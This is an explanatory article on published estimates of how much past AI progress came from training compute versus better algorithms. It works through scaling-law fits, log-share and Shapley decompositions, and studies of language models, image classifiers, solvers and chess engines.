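# How much of past AI progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms: the published estimates

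## How progress is divided between compute and algorithms

Since about 2012, AI systems have become much better at recognising images, predicting text and playing games. Developers trained them with far more computing power, and researchers found ways to get more out of each unit of it. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed. The answer matters for forecasts and policy because chips and electricity cost money and are easy to count, while a better method can spread to a rival within months. Both inputs grew over the same years, so separating their effects requires a model of how performance depends on each, and a decision about what exactly to divide.

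### The terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, researchers usually approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words or word-pieces of training text). Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Where developers do not publish those figures, researchers multiply training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and a utilisation rate, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) often assumed a utilisation rate of 30% in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, so some of the compute figures in this field are themselves estimates.

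Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability is always 1 in 20, the loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 20 in this example. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Halving perplexity from 20 to 10 lowers the loss only from about 3.0 to 2.3.

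A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and researchers fit the remaining constants to data. If α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by about 19% and leave the other two unchanged.

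Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If reaching a certain loss took 10^20 FLOP in 2018 and a quarter of that in 2020, efficiency rose fourfold in two years, a doubling time of 12 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares accounting for these gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so Anson Ho has suggested in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

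Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. With a fourfold gain, a run of 10^21 FLOP performs as well as a run of 4 × 10^21 FLOP would have with the reference year's methods. A single efficiency factor describes the gain only if it is the same for small and large runs, rather than growing with the size of the run.

### The share in logarithms

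Effective compute is a product, and products do not divide into percentages directly. If compute grows 16-fold and efficiency fourfold, effective compute grows 64-fold, and neither 16 nor 4 is a meaningful fraction of 64. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Let compute grow at a continuous rate c per year and efficiency at a rate a. After t years the logarithm of compute has risen by ct, that of efficiency by at, and that of effective compute by the two together. So

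compute's share = ct / (ct + at) = c / (c + a)

Compute's share of progress does not depend on the length of the period as long as compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow at constant rates. A growth rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so compute's share equals the doubling time of efficiency divided by the sum of the two doubling times.

Suppose, hypothetically, that compute doubles every 6 months and efficiency every 12. In two years, compute doubles four times and efficiency twice. Compute therefore accounts for four of the six doublings, or two-thirds, which matches the formula's result of 12 / (6 + 12). If developers then increase their spending more slowly, so that compute also doubles every 12 months, compute's share falls to one-half even though algorithms are still improving at the same rate. A change in the share is therefore weak evidence about the pace of research.

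### Shares of the fall in loss

Many people care about performance rather than effective compute, and the split is calculated differently for performance. In the same two-year example, compute rises 16-fold and efficiency rises 4-fold. If the loss starts at 2.8, has a floor of 2.0, and every fourfold rise in effective compute halves the part above the floor, the loss ends at 2.1, a fall of 0.7. (Real language models improve far more slowly than this; the steep curve keeps the numbers round.) The share of the 0.7 attributed to compute depends on whether the calculation changes compute or efficiency first.

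| Order of substitution | Path of the loss | Credit to compute | Credit to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2.8 → 2.2 → 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Efficiency first | 2.8 → 2.4 → 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average of both orders | | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Compute accounts for 86% of the progress if its contribution is counted first, and 43% if the contribution of algorithms is counted first. The order matters because the earliest improvements produce the largest gains, and these are attributed to whichever input is counted first. Developers changed both together, so there is no historical order to follow.

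Shapley decomposition, a method from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders, and compute gets 0.45 of the 0.7, or 64%. With three inputs, such as compute, data and algorithms, there are six. The credits always add up to the whole gain, and inputs that play the same role get the same credit. But because the method only divides up a joint result, it doesn't show what would have happened if compute had stood still. The table shows that in the row where efficiency alone rises from the starting point.

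Compute's share of progress depends on which quantity is being divided. In this example, compute accounts for 67% of the growth in effective compute, 64% of the fall in loss and 62% of the fall in perplexity. These figures are close partly by luck. If compute grew 1,024-fold instead of 16-fold, with the same fourfold efficiency gain and the same curve, its share would be 83% of the growth in effective compute but 74% of the fall in loss. On a curve that flattens out, either input alone could have delivered most of the gain, so averaging over the orders in which the inputs are added moves their shares closer to equal.

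### Earlier comparisons of hardware and software

The question is older than deep learning. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, a bold claim quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that algorithmic gains in game playing, factoring, physics simulations and other fields were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. Grace thought many of the figures were optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract attention and measurable qualities may improve faster than vague ones.

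Optimisation solvers, programs that search for the best plan under a set of constraints, allow a cleaner test because researchers can run old and new software on the same machine. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Algorithms became about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones, where some quantities must be whole numbers. By the log-share formula, hardware accounts for 58% of the combined speed-up on linear problems and 43% on mixed-integer ones. Koch and colleagues warn that their factors considerably understate the gains from software, since the old solvers could not finish many problems in any reasonable time. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, quotes far larger factors for mixed-integer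 solvers since the early 1990s, about 780,000 from software and 570,000 from hardware. That is an almost even split, similar to the shares from the 2022 paper, although the speed-ups are orders of magnitude larger.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the experiment on real machines in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The team ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III, and solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any solver in the group solved it. The old software solved 87 problems on the old machine. Upgrading either the machine or the software alone raised that to 124, and upgrading both raised it to 198. Each upgrade added 37 problems if it came first and 74 if it came second, so the Shapley average assigns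 half the gain to each. The second upgrade added more than the first, the reverse of the invented loss curve above, because better software made better use of the faster machine.

The estimates for chess are less settled. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites a study that found hardware roughly twice as important as software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an online post, instead compared versions of the Stockfish engine from 2013 and 2021. Desktop processors became 8 times faster over that period, while the old engine needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. Counted in doublings, hardware contributed three and software five, so hardware accounts for 37.5% of the progress. The post itself uses chess ratings and credits compute with 30 to 50%, depending on the rating list. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger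 computers?*, had pointed out that a contest on old hardware shows how much engines improved at the task the old engine was built for, while a contest on new hardware also rewards the newer engine for having adapted to bigger machines. Most measures of software progress mix these two kinds of improvement.

### The first measurement for neural networks

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made this comparison for deep learning. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. They trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations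 each used to reach the target. By 2019 the best one, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They estimated that the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have made the training 11 times cheaper.

Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is uncertain because it depends on how the models were trained and which accuracy target was chosen. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, and the factor would have been 30. Smoothing one training setting for the newer models often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that estimates of this kind can shift by about a factor of ten between an easy accuracy threshold and a hard one. Hernandez and Brown considered their figure an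 underestimate of algorithmic progress because a method that starts from AlexNet cannot count the advance that AlexNet itself represented.

Hernandez and Brown also combined the two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and efficiency on the AlexNet measure rose 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, and the log-share formula assigns about 80% of it to compute. They called this part of their work speculative, since it applies an efficiency trend from one image task to the largest runs in every field. The calculation does show why AI differs from the solvers. Algorithms contributed more than faster chips alone, a 44-fold gain against an 11-fold one, but developers also spent far more money and ran many more chips at once, and the calculation counts all of that as compute.

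Later researchers fitted statistical models to hundreds of published systems and reached different conclusions. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains in language models to compute scaling, while Erdil and Besiroglu find compute and algorithms about equally important in image recognition. Some researchers argue that compute still explains most of the best models' lead over the rest, and others that algorithms have matched or overtaken compute as a source of progress since 2023. Still others question whether progress can be divided this way, because some innovations help only at large scale, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from compute growth.

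## The view that compute did most of the work in language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University. They attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains between 2012 and 2023 to larger models and datasets, and the other 5 to 40% to better algorithms. They posted the paper in March 2024 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. These shares are the same in both versions, but several of the underlying numbers changed, mostly giving algorithms more credit.

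The study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step. It measures the performance of about 230 language models by their perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula mostly to results that other researchers had already published, rather than retraining models as Hernandez and Brown had done. They used the formula to calculate how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the passage of time.

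### Adding time to the scaling law

They started from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla. This law has no date in it. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text would reach the same loss in 2013 as in 2023. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially:

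N_eff = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the date when a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D were 0.7, a dataset of fixed size would be worth twice as much after one year. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

The first term after E is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data. α_param and β_data describe how quickly these errors shrink as developers scale up. α_year and β_year describe how quickly they shrink each year at a fixed scale. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its scale coefficient gives the growth rates g_N = α_year/α_param and g_D = β_year/β_data.

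In this formula, "algorithmic progress" is any improvement associated with a model's release date after accounting for its size and data. Two models released on the same day therefore have the same efficiency in the formula, even if one team used the newest methods and the other used old ones. The formula also assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective parameters and effective data by the same factors for small models as for large ones.

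Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, combining 15 structures with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each version to all the language models except one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for each model. They chose a structure they call model 7, which has separate constants A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Another structure, model 10, predicted marginally better, but it gives each benchmark its own rate of progress and so doesn't yield a single answer.

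Model 7 also sets the floor E to zero, because the data weren't sufficient to estimate E precisely. Including E changed the preprint's doubling time only slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

Model 7 explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Its mean squared error is about 0.048, so a typical prediction of the loss is off by about 0.22. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, or about 0.1 in loss. The typical error is about as large as two years of progress, so the trend is visible only across many models.

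Two of the rejected versions matter for the conclusion. In one, algorithms improve the exponents, so newer methods gain more from each increase in scale. With only this kind of progress, the formula predicted about as badly as one with no progress at all, and Ho and colleagues treated the effect as negligible. The other version replaces the separate terms for parameters and data with total compute. It gave a doubling time of one to five months, which would have made algorithms the larger contributor. Ho and colleagues rejected it, with good reason, because it ignores the need to balance parameters and data. It implies that a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens, but no amount of text makes a one-parameter model useful.

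### From the coefficients to a doubling time

Effective data doubles when e^(g_D t) equals 2, and effective parameters double in the same way. The doubling times are therefore:

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and with them the inverses of the doubling times:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The rounded coefficients in the preprint are enough to reproduce the main result.

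| | Scale coefficient | Yearly coefficient | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.059 | 11.8 years |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.900 | 9.2 months |
| Effective compute | | | 0.959 | 8.7 months |

Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data. Rounding alone could explain the gap, since a coefficient printed as 0.004 may be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045. They also checked the result by calculating how much the loss falls when a developer doubles compute and divides it optimally between parameters and data. They then calculated how long better algorithms take to produce the same fall, which gave 8.6 months.

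The study can estimate how fast efficiency grew overall, but it can't separate better use of parameters from better use of data. The table seems to attribute almost all algorithmic progress to better use of data, but the data don't support that split. In the resamples, a high rate for parameters tended to come with a low rate for data, and the reverse, so the sum varied much less than either rate. In the published version's cross-validation, a formula with no progress in parameters and a formula with no progress in data each predicted about as well as model 7. The study also can't separate better use of data from better data.

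For the published version, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their dataset. The coefficients became 0.083 and −0.001 for parameters, and 0.030 and 0.038 for data. These give a doubling time of about 6.6 months, while the reported median is 6.1 months. The median across different forms of the formula is 7.5 months, and the abstract still gives "approximately 8 months". The change from 8.4 to 6.1 months is well within the study's error margins, but it raises the yearly efficiency gain from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold.

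### Where the 60 to 95% comes from

Ho and colleagues calculated the shares separately. They chose pairs of language models, one older and one newer, and used the fitted formula to predict each model's perplexity. They then used the Shapley decomposition to divide the fall in perplexity among four inputs: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The share for "compute" is the sum of the shares for the first two.

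The range of 60 to 95% describes how this share varies from pair to pair, not the margin of error around a single share for all progress since 2012. In the published version, Ho and colleagues describe the pair-by-pair shares as "for illustrative purposes only", because the shares rest on a single set of fitted coefficients. They write that the analysis "weakly" supports the view that compute mattered more.

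"Compute" is also a loose label for what the calculation measures. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues attribute the 60 to 95% to "increased compute and training data". Counting larger datasets as compute is reasonable because they require more of it, but D in the main formula is the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens the model processed. Training on the same text 100 times instead of once raises compute 100-fold without changing N or D.

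Compute's share depends strongly on the time between the two models. At the preprint's fitted rates, algorithms make training about 2.6 times more efficient each year, regardless of what the models' developers did. If the newer model comes out one year later and uses 100 times more compute, compute accounts for 83% of the growth in effective compute. If the same increase takes five years, compute's share is 49%. Compute's share is therefore highest for pairs of models that are close in time but far apart in size.

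The shares also depend on whether progress is measured by effective compute, perplexity or loss. Suppose that, starting from the smallest model and dataset in the study, parameters and data each grow 1,000-fold over nine years, so compute grows a million-fold. If algorithms improve at the rates in the table above, the preprint's formula predicts that perplexity on the larger Wikipedia benchmark falls from about 105 to 15. Compute accounts for 62% of the growth in effective compute, but 68% of the fall in perplexity and 70% of the fall in loss.

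Compute gets a higher share here because doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter error by 4.6%, while doubling the data shrinks the data error by only 2.7%, and the fitted formula attributes nearly all algorithmic progress to the data term. Part of that higher share therefore depends on how algorithmic progress is divided between parameters and data, which the study can't measure reliably.

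### The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms

Ho and colleagues also make a simpler calculation, which they call stylised. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Over the same years, they write, the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. The log-share formula then gives:

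ln(1,000,000) / (ln(1,000,000) + ln(22,000)) = 13.8 / (13.8 + 10.0) = 58%

Ho and colleagues describe compute's share of 58% as "slightly under two-thirds", which overstates it a little. The figure is also below the range of 60 to 95%, but the two results don't contradict each other. The 58% is a share of the growth in effective compute along a smooth trend over nine years, while the range gives compute's share of the fall in perplexity between particular models, some only a year or two apart.

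The factor of 22,000 doesn't follow from the preprint's main result. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives 12.9 doublings in nine years, or a factor of about 7,400. Reaching 22,000 would take a doubling time of 7.5 months. The preprint bases this calculation on the median of its ten best-fitting versions, but that median is 7.8 months, which gives only about 14,700. The 22,000 matches the 7.5-month median across structures in the published version, although the 22,000 was already in the preprint.

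The million-fold growth in compute is approximate too. Ho and colleagues take it from an earlier finding that training compute doubled roughly every six months. Over nine years, that comes to 18 doublings, or a factor of 262,000. A chart in the published version shows a factor of 17 million. It includes a sharp jump around 2018 and 2019 that a steady doubling leaves out. With 17 million, compute's share is 62%, which fits "slightly under two-thirds" better than the number in the text does.

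The table shows compute's share of the growth in effective compute for each combination.

| Doubling time of efficiency | Gain from algorithms in nine years | Compute grew 262,000-fold | Compute grew 1 million-fold | Compute grew 17 million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months (preprint, model 7) | 7,400-fold | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| 7.8 months (preprint, ten best versions) | 14,700-fold | 57% | 59% | 63% |
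| 7.5 months (published, across structures) | 21,600-fold | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| 6.1 months (published, model 7) | 214,000-fold | 50% | 53% | 58% |

The gain from algorithms varies 29-fold between the first row and the last, but compute's share changes by only about eight percentage points because it depends on logarithms. However, the published version's preferred estimate, combined with a steady six-month doubling of compute, gives an even split between compute and algorithms. On this measure, the study supports a compute share between a half and two-thirds, which is a much weaker claim than "60 to 95%".

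Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure, and point out that they don't observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. This is partly unavoidable, because researchers rarely train language models small enough to show one. If a model from 2014 had used 10^18 FLOP, a 22,000-fold gain would mean matching it in 2023 with less than 5 × 10^13 FLOP. The figure instead comes from compounding a yearly trend over nine years, across models that were small at the start and very large at the end.

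Applying one estimate of algorithmic progress to models of all sizes is risky if the value of an innovation depends on scale. Older designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, can be more efficient than newer ones when models are small. Other innovations help more as models grow. One is the Chinchilla finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The preprint by Ho and colleagues estimates that correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. The published version lowers these estimates to 1.25 and 1.6. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern method could match a much larger one.

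Later experiments support the warning. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from the period at small scale and could account for less than a 10-fold gain.

A more direct check is to take one model and see how much less compute later models needed to match it. Ho and colleagues did this in an appendix for Megatron-LM, an early large model from Nvidia, and for ALiBi, a later transformer variant. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi. Over nine years, those rates would give gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold. With a million-fold rise in compute, compute's share of progress would be 68% or 75%. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these comparisons, since they involve few models and the answer depends on which one serves as the reference. In the preprint, three such comparisons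 gave halving times ranging from 5.9 to 14.9 months. Still, both comparisons in the published version show slower algorithmic progress than the fitted formula does, so they favour the view that most of the progress came from compute.

### How much the transformer contributed

The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies almost all of today's large language models. To estimate its contribution, Ho and colleagues added a multiplier to model 7 that lowers the predicted loss for transformers only. They fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks like the LSTM. Transformers had about 4.6% lower loss than other models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

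They converted this into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase compute to get the same benefit without the innovation. The result is 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A 4.6% reduction corresponds to this much compute because, in the fitted curve, loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the main formula, doubling both parameters and data takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by less than 4%. The estimate is for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and at 10^22 FLOP it is 6.6. The published version raises the main figure to 9.6.

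A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the preprint's rate, or about a fifth of the total gain since 2014 on a logarithmic scale, if that total is 22,000-fold. The transformer was therefore important, but most of the estimated progress came from other changes. Comparisons on other tasks can give much larger numbers. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system using 61 times less compute, although that comparison includes everything that changed between the two systems.

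The figure of 7.2 may be too low. Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do, and Ho and colleagues didn't control for the length of text available to each model when it made predictions. They also note that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. If developers couldn't have scaled recurrent networks to the size of GPT-3, some of the improvement that the Shapley decomposition assigns to compute required a better algorithm. The decomposition can't show this because it extends the same curve to calculate what extra parameters and data would have achieved with old methods.

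### How the estimate is used today

The study remains a standard source on algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, cites its published version for the claim that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, which is a doubling time of about 7.5 months. The report adds that the evidence can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold, and it puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. On these figures, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. Its share would be 70% if efficiency improved twofold a year and 47% if it improved sixfold, so the range given to policymakers includes the possibility that algorithms contributed more than compute.

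Bengio and colleagues also write that progress at the upper bound of the range, a sixfold gain each year, would let developers match current capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That figure is too low, since a sixfold yearly gain comes to about 1,300-fold over four years. Gains of 10 to 100 times over that period fit a yearly rate of two- to threefold.

Any such projection extrapolates far beyond the data behind the estimate. Ho and colleagues studied models only up to 2023, and they caution that their results give limited insight into future progress. They also left out everything that happens after pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues say now accounts for a growing share of the improvement.

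## The view that compute and algorithms contributed about equally in image recognition

Estimates for image classifiers differ from those for language models. In a study published in December 2022 and revised in 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu compared pairs of well-known classifiers. They attribute 25 to 70% of the gains in accuracy to better algorithms and about 30 to 50% to more training compute. Larger datasets explain another 12 to 28% where the newer model learned from more images. Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, rounds the result to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The study therefore does not support the common claim that two-thirds or more of AI progress came from compute.

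Part of the contrast with language models comes from definitions, because Ho and colleagues count larger datasets as part of compute's contribution. By that definition, compute's share for image classifiers would be 55% on Epoch AI's rounded figures, and from 29 to 75% for individual pairs. That range overlaps with the 60 to 95% for language models but is much lower overall.

### The models and their compute

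Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset by Neil Thompson and colleagues to 124 models. All of the models classify photographs from ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. Erdil and Besiroglu measured performance by top-1 accuracy, the fraction of test photographs for which the model's first guess is correct. This is stricter than Hernandez and Brown's top-five measure.

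Most papers on image classifiers don't report how much compute the training took, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. Where they knew the network's design, they counted the operations needed to process one image. They tripled that number, because calculating how to adjust the network takes about twice as many operations as producing a guess. They then multiplied by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. For other models, they based the estimate on the training time and the type of chip.

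They took at most three models from each paper. They left out later re-implementations of older designs, because the reported accuracies were unreliable and newer software might have improved the results. They also excluded models from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design, because these models probably scale differently.

Using models as their developers first trained them, rather than retraining them at one fixed size, can show the value of designs that work well only with a lot of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The error rate fell by more than half without any extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, a much newer design, did poorly with the same compute as the 1989 network, so a comparison at that scale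 would miss the value of vision transformers. The method's disadvantage is that the study's "algorithmic progress" includes adaptation to bigger computers, which Christiano had separated from other progress in chess.

### A formula with two ceilings

With the published estimates filled in, the formula for accuracy P is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

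C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula gives it an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. AlexNet actually reached about 63%.

The formula multiplies the two terms, so each one limits accuracy. Unlimited compute would push σ(C) to 1, but with AlexNet's dataset and 2012 methods, accuracy still could not rise above 86%. When both terms are close to 1, the error rate is roughly the sum of the error due to limited compute and the error due to limited data. The scaling law behind the language-model study has the same structure, but with model size in place of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu used compute instead because it fitted the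 data better.

As in the language-model study, the formula uses a model's release date as a proxy for algorithmic progress. It assumes that this progress happened at a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they had too few early models to test that assumption.

The sample also contains little information about the effect of larger datasets, because more than half of the models were trained on the same images. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula to random resamples of the data without restrictions, about 5% of the fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They therefore used priors, starting assumptions that each coefficient is probably close to zero. These work like a penalty on large coefficients, and Erdil and Besiroglu chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions for models left out of the fit. The priors also solved the problem that very different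 sets of coefficients could fit the data almost equally well.

### Five years against a hundredfold rise in compute

The coefficients show why the split comes out nearly even. Five years of better algorithms add 0.159 × 5 = 0.80 to the compute term. A hundredfold rise in compute adds 0.154 × ln 100 = 0.71. Starting from AlexNet and keeping the number of images fixed, the formula predicts these accuracies:

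| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2017 methods | 73.2% | 79.5% |

Accuracy rises by 18.8 percentage points in total. Compute adds 10.5 points if it is increased before the algorithm is improved and 6.3 if it is increased after, so its Shapley average is 8.4 points, or 45% of the gain. Algorithms account for the other 55%. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same method for their pairs of real classifiers. They also repeated the calculation with log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of accuracy, and the shares barely changed.

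Compute that grows a hundredfold over five years doubles every nine months. If it had doubled every six months, the pace Ho and colleagues cite for AI training in general, it would have grown about 1,000-fold and added 1.07 to the compute term. Compute would then account for 57% of the growth in effective compute, close to the 58% in the stylised calculation for language models. The two studies also estimate similar rates of algorithmic progress, so their findings differ less than their headline shares do.

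### The nine-month doubling time

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That figure is the average over 100 resamples, and it is probably longer than the 8.1 months given by the coefficients in the formula because a few resamples implied very slow progress. A doubling time of 8.95 months means efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. The paper also reports the gain as a logarithmic growth rate of 100.96% a year, which corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain rather than a doubling.

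This uncertainty makes the shares uncertain too. If compute doubles every nine months, its share of the growth in effective compute ranges from 28%, at the shortest efficiency doubling time in the interval, to 74%, at the longest. The best estimate is close to half, but a compute share of two-thirds is also consistent with the data.

Researchers still use the estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, again 2.5-fold, for both image and language models. Its developers thought it more likely than not that this pace would continue for another 10,000-fold gain. That is a long extrapolation from a sample too small to show whether the pace was constant in the past.

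Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more computing hardware or human researchers. One of the two conditions for this is that efficiency grows faster than research effort, which Tadepalli estimates is growing by 0.86 a year in natural logarithms. The nine-month doubling time from image recognition, one of four estimates that Tadepalli averages, implies that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, just above that threshold. The ends of its interval imply about 0.3 and 2.1, so the evidence from image recognition doesn't settle whether the condition is met.

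### Better use of compute or of data

Most of the algorithmic progress in the study lets developers do more with the same compute. Each year, better methods also made a dataset of fixed size as useful as one about 1.5 times as large, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no progress. In the Shapley decomposition, compute-saving methods account for 4 to 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy as data-saving ones.

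Under the fitted formula for language models, nearly all algorithmic progress came from better use of data instead. The two results may not conflict, because the formulas classify the same improvement differently. A method that helps a model learn more from each training step counts as saving compute in the image formula. The language formula has no term for the number of training steps, so the same method could count as better use of data. Neither sample was good enough to settle the question for its own field.

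### Why the estimate is faster than 16 months

Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved only every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's accuracy was too easy a target. An old design can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer designs save little. It might never reach a hard target, however much compute it gets, so the measured saving can be enormous. They used their own formula to estimate the halving time for five targets:

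| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time varies more than tenfold, but almost all of that variation comes from the last row. For a 2017 model trained on 1.28 million images, the published coefficients reproduce the first four rows to within a tenth of a month. They also suggest an explanation for the last row. With that many images, the data term limits accuracy to 86.7% in 2017, and the limit doesn't reach 88% until 2023. As accuracy approaches the limit, the compute required by the formula grows without bound, so a tiny improvement in the use of data saves a huge amount of compute. The 0.7-month figure therefore reflects the formula's behavior near its limit and is a poor guide to the pace of research.

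If the formula is right, the easy target explains very little of the gap, although the table was meant to support that explanation. Even for a target of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown ran old designs with modern software, and so missed some of the progress in that software. This is plausible for improvements that change how well a network learns. But many of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples are libraries that mostly make chips perform the same operations in less time. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so such libraries should hardly affect their result. Chance may be enough to explain the gap, since, as Epoch AI notes, Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

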